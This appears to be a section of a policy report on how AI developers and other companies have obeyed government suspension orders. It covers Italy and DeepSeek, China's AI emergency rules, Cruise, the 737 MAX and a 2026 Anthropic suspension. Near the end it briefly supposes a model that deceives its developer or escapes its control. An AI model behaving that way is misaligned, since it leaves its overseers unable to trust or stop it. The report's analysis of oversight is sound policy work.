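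American developers have much more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek had in Italy. Most of them have offices, customers and bank accounts there, and the Commission could collect a fine from their European assets. A developer based entirely in China could ignore the Commission as easily as DeepSeek ignored the Garante, unless European governments also blocked its service.

### China's emergency plans

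China treats AI emergencies as part of disaster planning. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
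3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI services. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. After an emergency, the provider is supposed to assess how well it responded.

A separate regulation requires providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that needs the regulator's approval for its next model therefore has a strong reason to obey an order about its current one.

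Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that the country's preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped. The published guidelines describe how companies should respond, but they don't show how quickly any Chinese developer has shut down a model.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

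On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it and nobody had mentioned the dragging.

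Cruise took its driverless cars off San Francisco's streets the same day California suspended its driverless operations. Two days later it stopped driverless operations in every other city, although California could not have ordered that. The suspension still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver, so its engineers could work on the fault. An order suspending an AI model could also allow supervised testing.

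The department gave Cruise a list of steps toward getting its permits back but never restored them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month, citing the cost and growing competition. Cruise was already losing a lot of money before the crash, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

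Cruise obeyed as soon as it received the order, but the order came three weeks after the crash. A government that depends on a company's account of an incident can easily lose that much time. The FRONTIER Act would leave the Secretary of Commerce dependent on smaller developers' accounts, because it gives the department no power to demand their internal records.

### The 737 MAX and the danger of waiting

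In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already warned pilots about the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

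On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for grounding the planes. It grounded them on March 13, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

U.S. airlines complied at once, and Boeing said it supported the grounding. The FAA let planes already in the air finish their flights, and airlines could get permission to fly empty planes to storage. Regulators who suspend an AI model might need similar exceptions for hospitals or power companies that could not safely lose it in the middle of a task.

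The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software and the agency had set new requirements for wiring and pilot training. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, a suspension that long would have needed a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. This would have required a lot of paperwork, but the government would have had to explain every 90 days why the repair was unfinished. China waited another year before clearing the aircraft to fly again, so a company that satisfies one government may still have to persuade others.

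### Speed and mistakes

Companies that obeyed stopped within two days of the order, and most of the delay came before it. The Garante acted ten days after the ChatGPT breach, and California acted 22 days after the Cruise crash. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but 135 days after its first. This suggests that Congress could speed up suspensions more by securing faster incident reports and better access to evidence than by raising penalties for slow compliance. The AI Kill Switch Act looks especially weak on this point because it would give companies 15 days to report an incident.

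These cases cannot show how often stop orders are mistaken. No regulator admitted that its order was an error, and no court reviewed any of the orders. A company usually wants to resume business more than it wants a ruling, so it accepts the regulator's terms, and the regulator can treat those terms as proof that it was right. OpenAI fought the later fine in court for over a year but never asked a court to lift the ban.

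The most harmful mistake in the four cases was the FAA's decision to leave the 737 MAX in service after the first crash. This supports the argument that officials should be able to act before they are certain. But the FAA had evidence from a crash that killed 189 people, as well as its own estimate of future accidents. Officials judging a new AI model may have only a worrying test result, and they can't learn from the 737 MAX case how much weight to give it.

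How long an order lasts depends heavily on what the company has to repair. OpenAI mostly had to write notices and build online forms, which took a month. Boeing had to redesign safety software and show regulators that it worked. Anthropic's June suspension was more like OpenAI's, because a new filter was enough to end it. If a model had deceived its developer or escaped its control, the repair might take longer than Boeing's, because nobody yet has a reliable test of whether such a model is safe.

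### Obedience when the stakes are higher

None of the four orders concerned a model that officials thought could cause mass harm. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came closer, since officials feared that Fable 5 could help attackers build cyberweapons. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but it doubted that the danger was real and expected to get its models back.

A credible threat to thousands of lives would probably make most companies quicker to obey. Their employees, customers and investors would press them to stop, and few executives would want responsibility for a disaster they had been ordered to prevent. But a developer might resist if it believed that its model was about to give it a decisive lead, or that a rival abroad would overtake it during the suspension. OpenAI risked only a month of Italian business in 2023, so its obedience is poor evidence of what a company would do in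 that position.

The cases also involved activities that outsiders could easily see. Anyone in Italy could check whether ChatGPT was available, and an airline could not hide passenger flights on a 737 MAX. A company's internal use of a model is much harder to see, so prompt compliance with these orders is weak evidence that companies would obey an order to stop such use.
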